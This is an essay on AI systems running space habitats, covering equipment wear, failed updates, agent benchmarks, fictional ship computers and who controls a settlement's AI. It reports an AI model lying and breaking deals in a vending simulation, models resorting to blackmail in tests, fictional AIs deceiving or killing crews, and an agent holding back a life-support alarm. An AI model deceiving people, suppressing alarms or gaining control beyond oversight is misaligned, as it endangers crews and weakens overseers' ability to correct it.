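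### Pumps and computers that wear out

A learned model that is accurate when a base opens may become less accurate as the equipment ages. Suppose the model was trained to predict pump failures using data from pumps less than two years old. By the tenth year, worn bearings make every pump vibrate more than any in the training data. The model may give false alarms every day, or its estimates may no longer indicate which pumps are likely to fail. Retraining it on recent readings can make things worse, because it may learn to treat the vibration of a nearly broken pump as normal.

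This kind of failure usually takes weeks or months to do harm, so specialists on Earth have time to help. The crew could keep fixed limits from the manufacturer's tests alongside the learned model, and occasionally open a pump to check whether its condition matches the model's prediction. They would spend hours dismantling healthy equipment, and might damage some of it.

Software can also adjust to worn equipment. *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes a control system for robotic landers on icy moons such as Europa. A lander there would have limited battery power and could waste much of its working life in safe mode, waiting for instructions from Earth. The system compares sensor readings with a model of how the equipment should behave and identifies the faulty part. If a joint in the robotic arm is damaged, the system recalibrates the arm so that work can continue.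 The team tested it on a lander arm at JPL. This is encouraging for a base's robots, but life-support equipment can fail in far more ways than a single arm, and recalibration needs at least one measurement that is still reliable.

The computers will wear out too. In Google's radiation test, the memory began to show irregularities after 2,000 rads, about 13 years' exposure in the planned orbit, while the other tests still ran correctly at 15,000 rads. A buried computer on Mars would probably receive much less radiation than that, so heat, dust or ordinary ageing might destroy it before radiation does. On Earth, technicians replace failed chips. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call this impractical in space and suggest launching spare capacity at the start.

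Mars is well placed for a flight from Earth only about every 26 months. If a base has 20 computers and each has a 5% chance of failing in a year, about two will fail between ships on average. With three spares, there is a 17% chance that more computers will fail than the crew can replace. Five spares reduce this to about 2%, but if one supply ship fails to arrive, the chance rises to 27%. These figures assume that the computers fail independently. A manufacturing fault in the whole batch would affect the spares as well, and a settlement could not make replacements without a chip industry.

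### Updates that break things

A crew that never updated its software would be stuck with the old errors and security holes, but updates can also cause failures. In November 1982 controllers sent new software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to help it manage its ageing batteries. The update overwrote the data that kept the lander's antenna pointing at Earth, and controllers never heard from it again.

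A faulty update can also disable independent backups all at once if it is installed on every one of them. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. In a habitat, the crew might have only minutes to take over from the failed computers.

In 2008, laptops infected with a virus called Gammima.AG reached the space station, according to Scientific American's *Game-playing astronauts infect NASA computers with virus*. The infection possibly came from a download or a personal memory card. It reportedly did not affect the station's operations, but some of the laptops had no virus protection. An attacker could harm a settlement with an update that behaved normally in every test and became dangerous months later. This would be especially hard to detect in a neural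 network, because engineers can't read its numbers as they would read a program.

Under NASA's standard, senior managers and safety authorities must approve any change that affects a vehicle's human-rating certificate. If a change makes the vehicle riskier for the crew, the programme must reapply for the certificate. A settlement could add a local rule that the crew run each update on one controller for a month while the other keeps the old version. The crew would need to be able to restore the old version without Earth's help. This precaution would leave known errors in place for another month, and would not stop an attack set to begin after the trial, on day 40. A backup with different software would be better protection because it would never receive the same update.

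### A year without supervision

AI agents can also fail by losing track of a long task. Futurism describes an early trial at a newspaper's office in which agents ran a vending kiosk, starting with $1,000. They ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

In 2025, the AI safety company Andon Labs introduced Vending-Bench, a simulated version of this job. In the second version, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and coping with deliveries that never come. Each model's score is its average final bank balance across five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

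Newer agents do much better than the agent that bought the fish. In July 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That was well below the human estimate, but the estimate may not apply when models compete.

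The main concern in that test was dishonesty. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 lied to suppliers and broke 11 agreements with its competitors. In a base, one agent might promise power to another and then use that power to improve its own results. Better memory would not solve this problem, which comes from badly chosen objectives.

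Average results are also a poor guide to rare collapses. If a model did well in all five runs, its true chance of failing in a given year could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A vending business can recover from a bad month more easily than a crew can. Restarting an agent every week from a short record checked by a person would limit how far its mistakes could build up, but the agent might lose useful details, and checking the record would take someone's time.

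A base would probably have several agents, and they would have to decide how far to trust each other. Xu, Qi and colleagues studied this in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), using 19 invented situations, six of them in a Mars colony. In each, one agent asked for help from another that held sensitive information. In an example set in the deep sea, an agent that needed to repair a submarine module asked for an access code.

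The researchers set the second agent's trust in the first at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and ran 1,488 exchanges using four language models. With more trust, the agents completed more tasks but also revealed more information than the tasks required. The design partly explains this result, because the trust setting also controlled how strictly the agent refused requests and how much detail it gave.

Two safeguards reduced the leaks. One split a secret into parts so that no single agent could reveal it, and the other added a guardian agent to supervise. Neither greatly reduced task success in the experiment, but having to collect several parts of an access code during a fire could delay the response. The study measured what agents revealed. It did not test whether they accepted false reports from each other, and accepting such reports might be more dangerous in a habitat than leaking secrets.

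### From a bad sensor to a late alarm

Small failures can combine. In a hypothetical base, six people and a greenhouse share 300 cubic metres of air. The crew breathes out 6 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day. A machine removes 4 kilograms and the crops take up the other 2, which keeps the level at 0.1%. An alarm should sound at 0.5%.

Over several months, the carbon dioxide sensor drifts until it shows half the true value. The AI agent that sets the greenhouse lamps once a week reads 0.05%. It calculates that the crops have too little carbon dioxide to use full light, so it dims the lamps to save power. The crops then take up only 1 kilogram a day, and the other kilogram stays in the air.

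The true carbon dioxide level passes 0.5% after about two days, but the sensor doesn't read 0.5% until the true level reaches 1%, on the fifth day. A second agent, which filters alarms so that the crew can sleep, queries the lighting agent, which reports that carbon dioxide has been scarce all week. The second agent classes the alarm as a probable sensor fault and holds it until morning. By then the level is about 1.1% and some of the crew have headaches.

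| Stage | Safeguard that would stop it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor drifts | Monthly check with a reference gas | Crew time and bottled gas |
| The agent dims the lamps | Compare the reading with the amount the crew breathes out | Extra software to test |
| Carbon dioxide builds up | A remover controlled by a different type of sensor | Another set of spares |
| The alarm sounds late | A separate alarm with its own sensor | More false alarms |
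| The second agent holds the alarm | A rule that AI cannot delay life-support alarms | Lost sleep |

Any one of these safeguards would have been enough, but a second sensor from the same batch might not have been, because it could have drifted in the same way. A second copy of the lighting agent would not have helped, because it would have received the same reading and dimmed the lamps too.

Nobody in this example intended harm, and each agent decided reasonably given the information it had. An engineer who examined the two agents separately might find no fault in either. To find the weakness beforehand, the designers would need to feed a false reading into the whole system and see how far it spread.

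### Why distance makes the same fault worse

James Oberg, a former NASA mission controller, wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the 2007 computer failure would probably have been fatal on the way to Mars. That may be too strong, because the crew restarted the computers with cables they had on board, before any replacements arrived. But the repair took days, and a shuttle helped hold the station steady in the meantime. A ship travelling alone would need to carry its own backup for holding steady.

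The later repair also depended on deliveries. A cargo ship brought new computers and cables, but one cable was 40 centimetres too short. The cosmonauts found that the old cable was still sound and left it in place. If it had been corroded, they could have asked for another, but a crew on Mars might have to wait two years for a replacement.

A long wait for a replacement also makes a second failure more likely. If each of the pair of air controllers has a 1% chance of failing in a year and one fails, the chance that the other fails during a two-month wait is about 0.17%. Over a 26-month wait, it is about 2.2%, or 13 times as high. The crew would also have nowhere nearby to escape to, and might be slow to take over if they had lost their repair skills through lack of practice.

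A larger settlement would have workshops, more specialists and perhaps several separate habitats where people could take shelter. It would also have more equipment that could fail. With 20 pairs of controllers running for 50 years, the chance that both controllers in at least one pair fail in the same year is about 10% if all failures are independent. If a tenth of failures share a cause, the chance is about two in three. Designers should therefore expect to lose a controller and its backup together at some point, and divide the settlement into sections that can be sealed off, each with enough stored air for people to survive while they make repairs.

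## Which conflicts in fiction would survive an engineer's reading?

Novelists and film-makers have imagined crews who depend on a ship's computer for years and quarrel with the ship's owners on Earth, and no trial has come close to reproducing these situations. Their stories can't show how often such things would happen, because the author decides what goes wrong, but they can show how a particular arrangement of people, orders and machines might fail.

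In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), the information technology consultant Roger Clarke reads Isaac Asimov's robot stories as an engineer would, as thought experiments about a design. An engineer reading a story about a ship's computer would look for the cause of the conflict and its nearest equivalent in real equipment, then set aside whatever exists only for the plot. A conflict survives this reading if it could still arise with ordinary technology. It can survive even if a simple precaution would have prevented it, because real projects miss them too. For example, engineers found a timing error in Remote Agent two years before another of the same kind froze it in flight.

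### "Runaround": two rules in balance

In Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), two men arrive on Mercury to restart a mining station left empty for ten years. Their life support will soon fail unless they get selenium, so they send a robot called Speedy to a nearby pool of it. When Speedy does not return, the men find it running in a huge circle around the pool and quoting Gilbert and Sullivan.

Asimov's robots follow three laws. They must not harm people or let them come to harm, they must obey orders unless this would break the first law, and they must protect themselves unless this would break either of the others. In his story "Runaround", a robot called Speedy is sent to fetch selenium from a pool on Mercury. Speedy was expensive, so its makers strengthened the third law, and the man who sends it gives the order casually, so the second law has less force. The area near the pool is dangerous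 to robots, so self-protection drives Speedy away when it gets close, and the order draws it back when it is further out.

Some invented numbers show how this produces a circle. Suppose the order pulls the robot towards the pool with a constant strength A, while the danger pushes it away with strength B/r², where r is the distance from the pool in metres. The two balance where A = B/r², so r = √(B/A). If A is 1 and B is 10,000, the robot stops approaching at 100 metres. Quadrupling the strength of self-protection doubles that distance, and quadrupling the strength of the order halves it. In this model, no order, however strong, would get the robot all the way to the pool.

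In *Happy Birthday, Isaac Asimov!*, the roboticist Murphy (2019) compares Speedy's behaviour to potential fields, a method real robots can use to steer, in which the destination attracts the robot and obstacles repel it. A robot can get stuck where the two forces cancel out. *2 Runaround*, a notebook for a robotics course, uses the story to teach this problem and draws the competing forces as hills and valleys on a map.

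Roger Clarke suggests programming a robot to recognise a deadlock and then either choose an option at random or move a short distance and try again. The short move would not have helped Speedy, because the same forces would have returned it to the circle. Choosing at random between fetching the selenium and going home would have worked. A better robot would plan the whole trip instead of reacting to the forces at each point. It might calculate that two minutes at the pool would do it little damage, and then fetch the selenium.

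The deadlock is therefore realistic. It is less believable that a robot on a vital errand has no time limit and sends no message when it makes no progress. No one told Speedy that the men would die without selenium. If it had known, the first law would have overridden its self-protection. One of the men eventually has to walk out into the heat and put himself in danger to trigger that law.

### HAL 9000's secret

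In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts are awake and three are hibernating. HAL predicts a fault in the antenna, but the astronauts find nothing wrong. They privately discuss disconnecting HAL, which reads their lips. It kills one of them outside the ship, locks the other out and turns off the hibernating crew's life support. The survivor, David Bowman, gets back in through a manual emergency airlock and shuts HAL down.

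Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* explains HAL's behaviour, which the film does not, and his sequel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982) goes into more detail. HAL was built to process information "without distortion or concealment", but it had orders to hide the purpose of the mission, an investigation of an alien object, from the two astronauts who were awake. If the crew were dead, it would have nobody to deceive. A senior space official gave the order in the novel of *2010*. In the film version, it came from the White House without his knowledge, so even the people in charge of the mission might not know everything their computer had been told.

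Contradictory orders like HAL's could arise without exotic technology, and engineers have treated HAL as a design failure. In a 2019 survey of fictional robots mentioned in engineering papers, Omar Mubin and colleagues found one paper that blamed HAL's designers because they "failed to prioritize its goals properly". The order to keep a secret would have done far less harm if the commander had known that a secret existed.

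HAL also controls too much. It operates the doors, the pods used for work outside and the life support of the three sleeping crew members. A separate controller with a few fixed rules could have kept the sleepers alive whatever HAL did. In the film, mission control's 9000 computer disagrees with HAL about the antenna, and HAL blames human error. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett and Stork, 2020) quotes a line from the novel that compares HAL to "a neurotic who could not observe his own symptoms". No component should be relied on alone to detect its own faults, as shown by the computer that answered "bird" 39 times in a proton beam. *HAL's Legacy* (Stork, 1998), a book comparing HAL with real computers, includes a chapter on fault tolerance that takes its title from HAL's boast of being "foolproof and incapable of error".

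The hardest step to believe is HAL's move from a contradiction to murder. HAL could have told the astronauts that it was not allowed to discuss the purpose of the mission, and killing them would leave nobody to repair the ship. But the step looks less far-fetched than it did in 1968, because language models have resorted to blackmail and worse in contrived tests. Anthropic thinks its own models did so partly because they were imitating AIs in fiction, which may include HAL.

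### A trainer's habits in "Ananke"

In Stanisław Lem's "Ananke" (1971), a new spaceship crashes while landing on Mars under computer control, though the computer does not rebel. A pilot called Pirx joins the investigation. Culture.pl's *Tales of Pirx the Pilot* says the software was trained by Cornelius, a retired commander who used to torment his crews over insignificant details and had lost his job as a pilot because of an obsessive personality disorder. His training gave the computer far more tasks than it could handle at the critical moment of the landing.

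The timing problem is easy to reproduce. Suppose a computer must correct a ship's engines every 100 milliseconds, and each extra check takes 2 milliseconds. Twenty checks take 40 milliseconds, which leaves enough time for steering. Sixty take 120 milliseconds, so each correction falls further behind schedule, even though every check may be reasonable by itself.

In July 1969, two years before Lem's story appeared, a real landing computer was overloaded during Apollo 11's descent by unnecessary signals from a radar that the crew did not need for landing. Unlike Cornelius's computer, it had been programmed with a priority for each job, so it dropped the less important ones and kept steering while alarms alerted the crew to the overload.

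A computer could learn its trainer's preferences, much as language models learn to flatter, but it would not catch a personality disorder. If Cornelius rewarded thoroughness and never penalised delay, the software would learn to be thorough no matter how long it took. It is less plausible that nobody ran a full landing rehearsal with every sensor active, which would probably have exposed the problem.

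Pirx identifies one culprit, Cornelius, who accepts the blame and kills himself. An accident board would also ask who hired a trainer with that history and who approved the software without a load test. Any other ship with the same software would have the same fault.

Oramus (2016), in *The Uncanny Robots of Pilot Pirx*, finds robots "tainted" by their makers' humanity in several other Lem stories. In "The Inquest", a company hires Pirx to assess a crew that secretly includes androids. One android, Calder, arranges an accident that would kill the humans and let the androids save the ship, proving their usefulness. The plan depends on Pirx giving an order, but he hesitates and says nothing, and Calder's attempt to improvise destroys him. Pirx was lucky that his silence foiled the plan, but the conflict is still relevant to engineers because a system with a stake in a test's result has a reason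 to interfere with the test.

### Orders the crew never saw

In Ridley Scott's film *Alien* (1979), a commercial ship interrupts its journey home to investigate a signal. When a crew member is infected, an officer named Ripley refuses to break quarantine, but Ash, the science officer, opens the airlock to him. A creature gets aboard this way and starts to kill the crew. Ripley later discovers that the company has secretly ordered the creature's return for study, even if the crew die, and that Ash is an android whose job is to make sure this happens.

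The hidden order is the most realistic thing in the film. Companies that build products on language models routinely give the models instructions that users don't see, most of them harmless, such as a list of subjects to avoid. A company could use the same kind of instruction to make a habitat's AI report faults to its manufacturer before telling the crew. A real company might also give cargo a high value in a scheduling program and leave out the effects of crew fatigue. It would be unlikely to write down that its crew was expendable, and no single employee would have to intend any harm.

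A crew would need a way to inspect the AI before relying on it. Roger Clarke makes this point with another Asimov story, in which officials obtain robots that cannot injure people but have no duty to rescue them. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. Checking a neural network for this seemingly small change would be much harder than reading the text of a law.

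In Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), an autopilot keeps following an order after the reason for it has gone. Humanity has left a polluted Earth on ships owned by a huge company. When the clean-up fails, the head of the company secretly orders the ships' autopilots never to return. Some 700 years later, a robot brings one of the ships a living plant, which shows that Earth has recovered. The captain wants to go home, but the autopilot tries to get rid of the plant and confines him to his quarters. He eventually reaches a switch that restores manual control.

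Old instructions often stay in force because nobody remembers to remove them. The Nauka module's software apparently went on treating it as a free-flying ship after it had docked. Roger Clarke describes a similar problem with a robot told to do nothing until it hears its name. A person would notice if the caller could no longer return and would stop waiting, but a robot that took the order literally might not. The autopilot's order in WALL-E needed an expiry date, or at least a statement that it applied only while Earth was uninhabitable. The captain could then have cancelled it by showing the autopilot the plant.

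A ship is unlikely to run for 700 years without new parts, and an AI might lose its instructions long before then. Chapter 3 of *Robotics Through Science Fiction* (2019) describes Vernor Vinge's "Long Shot" (1972), in which a spacecraft has flown for so long in such bad conditions that it no longer remembers its mission. Keeping several copies of an order helps protect it from damage, but also makes it harder to remove once it is outdated.

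### A ship that takes sides in "Aurora"

Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora* (2015) follows about 2,000 people on a ship that has taken generations to reach another star. The first settlers to land on a moon there die of an unknown infection. The rest split over whether to try another world nearby or return to Earth. When they begin to fight, the AI that runs the ship uses its control to stop them. Eventually one group stays and the other returns to Earth.

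Of the six conflicts, this one needs the least invention because it arises from residents wanting incompatible things from one ship, without a malfunction or a secret order. The AI already controls the doors between the ship's sections because it must be able to seal off a fire or a leak, and the same control lets it confine a crowd. Its designers told it to look after the people on board, but that instruction gives it little guidance once those people are fighting each other.

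The quality of the AI's judgement is harder to accept. The AI acts late, uses limited force and seeks an outcome that both groups can survive. It narrates most of the book, so readers can judge its reasons. People locked in a corridor would hear only an announcement, and would have no quick way to tell whether the AI was impartial or had taken the other side.

### Machines that help

In Duncan Jones's film *Moon* (2009), Sam Bell works alone at a lunar mine with an AI called GERTY. He discovers that he is one of a series of clones and that the company has been deceiving him. GERTY has taken part in the deception, but it is also responsible for looking after him. When he asks directly, it tells him the truth. It gives him access to records he needs and later suggests that he erase its memory so that the company cannot learn what he has done.

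GERTY faces nearly the same conflict as Ash, between keeping a company's secret and helping a person, but unlike Ash, it helps the person. The critic Alexander Wiegel contrasts HAL, a product of the "technology paranoia" of 1968, with GERTY, a "quiet savior" from a time when the public knew computers better. An engineer would be less comfortable with either machine. GERTY's behaviour is welcome because the company is doing something terrible, but a crew could not predict when an AI like this would break its owner's rules.

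In Asimov's "Reason" (1941), a robot on a space station insists that it is superior to the two men in charge and keeps them out of the control room. It then holds the station's energy beam steadier than they could have. The men let it continue, which is reasonable while the robot works, but they have no plan for when it fails.

Helpful machines are common in fiction. The robots in *Interstellar* are brave and funny, and the AIs of Iain Banks's Culture novels run a comfortable civilisation. They are less often at the centre of the plot because a machine that solves problems removes the obstacles a story needs. Perseverance's planner, which saves a few minutes each day, would give a film little conflict. In *Moon* the conflict comes from the company, so GERTY can be kind.

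Fiction is a bad guide to how often flying with an AI would end in disaster. If only one crew in 1,000 had a disaster, novelists and journalists would write about that crew.

### Do these stories mislead people?

Rebellion has been the standard plot since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" and ends with the robots wiping out humanity. Asimov grew tired of this plot and wrote in a 1980 essay, quoted by Inside Science, that a robot "should be engineered to meet certain safety standards" like any other machine. The political scientist Isabella Hermann argues that fictional androids and conscious computers distract people from the risks of present-day AI, and that such stories often make more sense as comments on society. A crew that had learned about AI from *2001* might watch for hostility and overlook a drifting carbon dioxide sensor.

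Fiction can also be too reassuring. Murphy complains that the public treats the Three Laws as essential to any ethical robot, although Asimov deliberately gave them subtle contradictions so that he would never run out of plots. Three well-chosen sentences would not make a habitat's AI safe, as "Runaround" illustrates.

A study of the 142 most influential AI films from 1920 to 2020 found that they often portray the makers of AI as lone geniuses. But a real base would buy its software from many companies, and someone like Pirx might find no single person responsible for an accident.

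Engineers seem to favour the friendlier machines in fiction. Mubin and colleagues counted 121 mentions of 21 famous fictional robots in engineering papers and classed 60 as hopeful, 40 as neutral and 21 as gloomy. WALL-E came first with 20 mentions, ahead of HAL with 15, while the Terminator had two. Mubin and colleagues suspected that engineers avoided the darker examples out of unease or ignorance. The counts measure how often engineers cite these robots, not whether the films have changed anyone's judgement about a real system.

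The stories are good at showing problems that engineers tend to neglect. In *2001*, *Alien*, *WALL-E* and *Moon*, the people on board don't know what the owners have told the machine. HAL and the autopilot in *WALL-E* also control so much equipment that one disagreement puts everyone in danger. These are faults in organisation and layout, and they would matter just as much if the computer had no mind. The four films are famous examples and not a fair sample of the genre, but a designer could still learn more from them than from a list of component failure rates, because they raise the questions of who can see the AI's instructions and how many vital systems it controls.

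### How to build a plausible scenario

A writer will find it more useful to start with the conditions and see what conflict they produce than to start with a rebellious AI and then have to explain why nobody could stop it. Six conditions are enough for a first attempt: the date, the round-trip communication delay, the population, the AI's authority, whom it answers to, and how long actions take to have an effect.

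The story's date determines what the AI can do and how the base gets its supplies. An engineer can then compare the time to effect with the time that the crew and Earth would each need to understand the problem. If neither can understand it in time, the AI will decide by default. The engineer then considers which principals would be unhappy with the result, and finally changes one condition at a time. If changing a condition makes the conflict disappear, that condition is a good place for engineers to start.

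The three scenarios below are illustrations, not forecasts, and all their numbers are invented unless they come from the plans and delays already described.

| | Lunar base, 2034 | Mars outpost, 2060 | Mars settlement, 2110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip delay | 5–14 seconds | 40 minutes | 6–44 minutes |
| Population | 4 | 24 | 5,000 |
| AI's authority | Can switch off non-essential equipment | Can shut down the reactor but not restart it | Certifies new housing as safe |
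| Principals | Crew, NASA, battery supplier | Crew, space agency | Residents, their council, the agency that founded the settlement |
| Time to effect | Five days | One hour | Years |

The lunar base faces 120 hours of darkness. Life support and heating need 8 kilowatts, and a laboratory with a freezer full of ice samples needs another 2, for a total of 1,200 kilowatt-hours. The battery held 1,500 kilowatt-hours when new, and the supplier's software always keeps a fifth in reserve, so the crew could use exactly 1,200. The battery has since lost a fifth of its capacity and now holds 1,200 kilowatt-hours. The crew can use 960 of these, which is enough for life support and heating but not for the laboratory.

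The AI schedules a laboratory shutdown. The crew want to keep the laboratory running on the battery reserve, which is just large enough. The reserve could also run life support for 30 hours if the darkness lasted longer than expected or the solar panels failed to restart. Nobody on board knows whether the supplier chose the limit to protect the crew or to make the battery last until its warranty ends.

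There are five days to decide and the communication delay is only seconds, so the supplier's engineers can explain the limit and NASA can agree a compromise, such as running the freezer for half the time. A serious conflict is likely only if the AI switches the laboratory off without warning and the crew find the samples melted. The simplest remedy is for the software to display the reason for each limit beside the number.

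At a Mars outpost, the reactor stands a kilometre from the habitat because of its radiation. One night its sensors detect a possible coolant leak, which, if real, will ruin the reactor within an hour. A robot would need 90 minutes to drive there, remove the covers and look. Specialists on Earth would need 30 minutes to study the readings, and messages to and from Earth would take another 40. The AI estimates a 5% chance that the leak is real and shuts the reactor down.

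The reactor takes two days to restart. The batteries keep the people warm but not the greenhouse, and a crop dies. The sensor turns out to have been wrong. The shutdown was still sensible, because the outpost had stored food and might have had to wait 26 months for another reactor. But if the AI shuts the reactor down whenever the chance of a leak reaches 5%, about 19 of every 20 such shutdowns could be needless.

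After the third lost crop, somebody disconnects the AI from the reactor's shutdown switch, which leaves the reactor with no automatic protection. If each alarm had a 5% chance of being real, there was an 86% chance that the first three would all be false, so the crew have learned almost nothing about whether the AI is too cautious. Everyone has behaved reasonably, including the crew, who refuse the agency's order to reconnect the AI because they are the ones who lose the food and do the replanting.

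Three hardware changes could help with the reactor alarms without making the AI more obedient. A camera under the reactor's covers or a second type of coolant sensor could settle most alarms in ten minutes. A heater for the greenhouse would not prevent false alarms, but it would reduce their consequences enough for the crew to tolerate them.

In the 2070s the founders required the settlement to store 800 days of food for every resident, a little more than the 26 months between supply ships. At 0.6 kilograms of dry food per person per day, 5,000 people need 2,400 tonnes. The stores are full. Another 100 residents would need 48 tonnes more, so the AI will not certify any new housing until somebody digs another store.

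The AI has never forbidden anyone to have a child, but young couples cannot get a home. They point out that the settlement now grows nearly all its food on several separate farms, and say 200 days would be plenty. That would take only 600 tonnes. Older residents remember a crop disease that spread through every farm in a month. The founding agency on Earth, which still pays for the supply ships, wants to keep the rule.

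By 2110 the AI would probably understand farming better than anyone in the settlement. When the council asks, it estimates that a 200-day reserve would run out about once in 2,000 years. Nobody can check this independently, since the settlement has existed for only 40 years and the AI manages the farms that supply the data. Some residents accept the figure, while others notice that the AI's maintenance plans would be easier with fewer stores.

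The main problem here is the age of the rule. Roger Clarke warned in 1993 that a later culture might struggle to win the right to change the values built into the machines it inherited, especially if those values were scattered throughout the system. In this settlement, the 800-day figure could be written separately into the programs for housing, farming, water and birth planning, so even a unanimous council might change it in one program and leave it in force in the other three. Time to effect hardly matters, because the residents could argue for years without anyone going hungry.

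## Who would hold power in a settlement whose air and water are run by software?

A council that cannot change an old food rule does not fully govern its settlement. Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, has worried since 2008 about a simpler version of this problem, in which people who need manufactured air have to stay on good terms with whoever makes it.

### Why Cockell expects tyranny

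On Earth, people who quarrel with the authorities still have air to breathe and can often move away. On Mars, they would need a spacesuit and another habitat willing to take them in. Returning to Earth would require a seat on a ship that leaves about every 26 months. Cockell's *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008) argues that lethal surroundings will require more safety rules than even polar stations have, and that people's dependence on one another will give the authorities ways to control them. He fears that the laws needed to protect freedom would be so extensive that they would become "a form of despotism".

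Cockell (2015) points out in *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth* that necessary rules and oppressive ones can also look alike. Suppose a governor bans gatherings of more than 20 people in one room. The fans might not be able to handle a larger group, or he might fear protests. Residents who don't understand the ventilation cannot tell which reason is behind the ban.

Waller argues in *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance in the Space Domain* that early settlements of tens or hundreds of people will probably be authoritarian. They will begin as missions with commanders, and companies don't let their staff elect management. Residents will be unable to leave, and open criticism may look like a threat to everyone's safety. Waller compares such settlements to the British and Dutch East India Companies, which ruled territory under charters from governments at home. However, he counts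 any political order without competitive elections as authoritarian, which would include a research station with a popular commander, so his argument gives good reasons to expect few elections but weaker reasons to expect cruelty.

Cockell does not think tyranny is inevitable, but in a summary of his book *Interplanetary Liberty* (Zeringue, 2022), he recommends that settlers assume it will emerge, so that they put checks in place early. He calls part of this "freedom engineering" and describes it in *Freedom Engineering in Space* (Space Settlement Progress). A settlement would have many oxygen plants, including greenhouses, and more than one transport company. It would use few cameras and microphones, even though they could help engineers find structural faults. It would publish who makes the oxygen and who pays for it. Residents chosen by lot would attend meetings about air and water and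 write public reports, and safety officials would serve limited terms.

Cockell accepts that a determined despot with enough support could still take over. He aims to make that harder by ensuring that many safeguards would have to fail first. The argument relies on history and on harsh places on Earth, since nobody has yet lived in a society that manufactures its own air.

### When software does the rationing

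A ruler who wanted to ration air without software would need technicians to turn the valves and guards to watch the residents. If one guard could watch 50 people, a settlement of 5,000 would need 100 guards on each of three shifts. Any of those 300 guards, 6% of the population, might refuse an order or tell a friend about it. Software could do the same work, so a ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate.

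Software would also weaken some of Cockell's safeguards. Ten oxygen plants in ten buildings give residents little protection if one program controls them all. Removing the cameras would not guarantee privacy, because life support needs sensors in every room. Six people meeting for an hour in a closed 50-cubic-metre room would raise its carbon dioxide by more than a quarter of a percentage point. If fans kept the air fresh, their records would show the extra work. Anyone who could read the carbon dioxide or fan records would know that a meeting had taken place.

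Software would also change how rules are enforced. A police officer usually acts after someone breaks a rule, and the suspect can argue with her. Software that keeps a door locked stops the person from breaking the rule at all, and they can only appeal later. This is an advantage when the rule restricts entry to a reactor room, but if the rule limits who may visit whom, it would give whoever wrote it great power over everyday life.

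The Space Review's *A tale of two Martian cities* compares an imagined US-led city that has open and varied AI with a Chinese-led one where AI supports state control and officials monitor residents' bodies. It projects that the open city would grow faster, but this follows from its assumptions about innovation and the cost of security. The difference between countries may also matter less than the essay suggests, because a private company could install the same monitoring.

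### Four powers over an AI

Controlling an AI involves at least four powers, and different people could hold each of them.

| Power | Residents | Company | Government on Earth | The AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting its objectives | Vote on the oxygen reserve | Puts its own targets in the contract | Makes a safety margin part of the licence | Turns a vague instruction into numbers |
| Changing its code | Local engineers install updates | Sends updates by radio | Must approve each update | Rewrites its own programs |
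| Reading its data | See public records of air and water | Collects all records at headquarters | Sends inspectors | Chooses which readings to show people |
| Switching it off | Two elected officials hold keys | Lets the software licence expire | Orders a shutdown | Runs equipment that nobody else can operate |

An AI could acquire the powers in the last column without rebelling. If residents told it only to "keep everyone safe", it would have to choose the safety margins itself. If they forgot how to run the air plants, they could not safely switch the AI off, even if the law allowed them to. Regular practice at running the plants and a simple backup controller would help them keep that ability.

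Whoever can change the code can override the objectives that others set. Suppose the council votes for a 30-day oxygen reserve, and the company's next update lowers the amount the program counts as a day's supply. The screen would still show 30 days, but the tanks would hold less oxygen than the council intended. Residents could discover this only by reading the raw data or measuring the tanks.

Access to data can also expose residents. Data on total oxygen production would help them check on the company, but data on each household's use would reveal who had guests. A settlement could publish the totals and keep household records closed, even to the council.

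SpaceX already combines several roles that a settlement might want to separate. It builds rockets and plans cities on other planets, and it merged with the AI company xAI in February 2026, according to Goldman and Isidore (2026) in *SpaceX files for long-awaited public stock offering*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Won't Get Paid His New SpaceX Bonus* reports that the company's plans include robots to maintain life support and AI that runs locally on Mars. When SpaceX filed those plans in May, Musk controlled 85.1% of the shareholder votes, according to LatestLY's *Inside Musk's SpaceX IPO Prospectus*.

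In a settlement built on that plan, one shareholder could choose the people who set the AI's objectives, write its code, collect its data and decide whether the next ship flies. Cockell's *Disobedience in Outer Space* (2016) quotes the philosopher Erik Persson, who warns of "an extreme asymmetry in power" when the body that governs a settlement also supplies its life support. Persson wants lawmakers to be separate from the people who run the settlement.

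### What space law leaves open

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives governments on Earth considerable authority over a settlement. Article VI makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need its "authorization and continuing supervision". Under Article VIII, the state that registers a spacecraft or habitat keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it and its personnel. If an American company launched a habitat that the United States registered, the United States would have jurisdiction inside it and a duty to supervise the company.

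A company cannot avoid this with a contract. In 2020 SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, asked its test customers to recognise Mars as "a free planet" over which no government on Earth had authority (Salmeri 2020). The Space Review's *The legal aspects of outer space settlers and settlements* argues that the clause contradicts Article VI and would be unenforceable.

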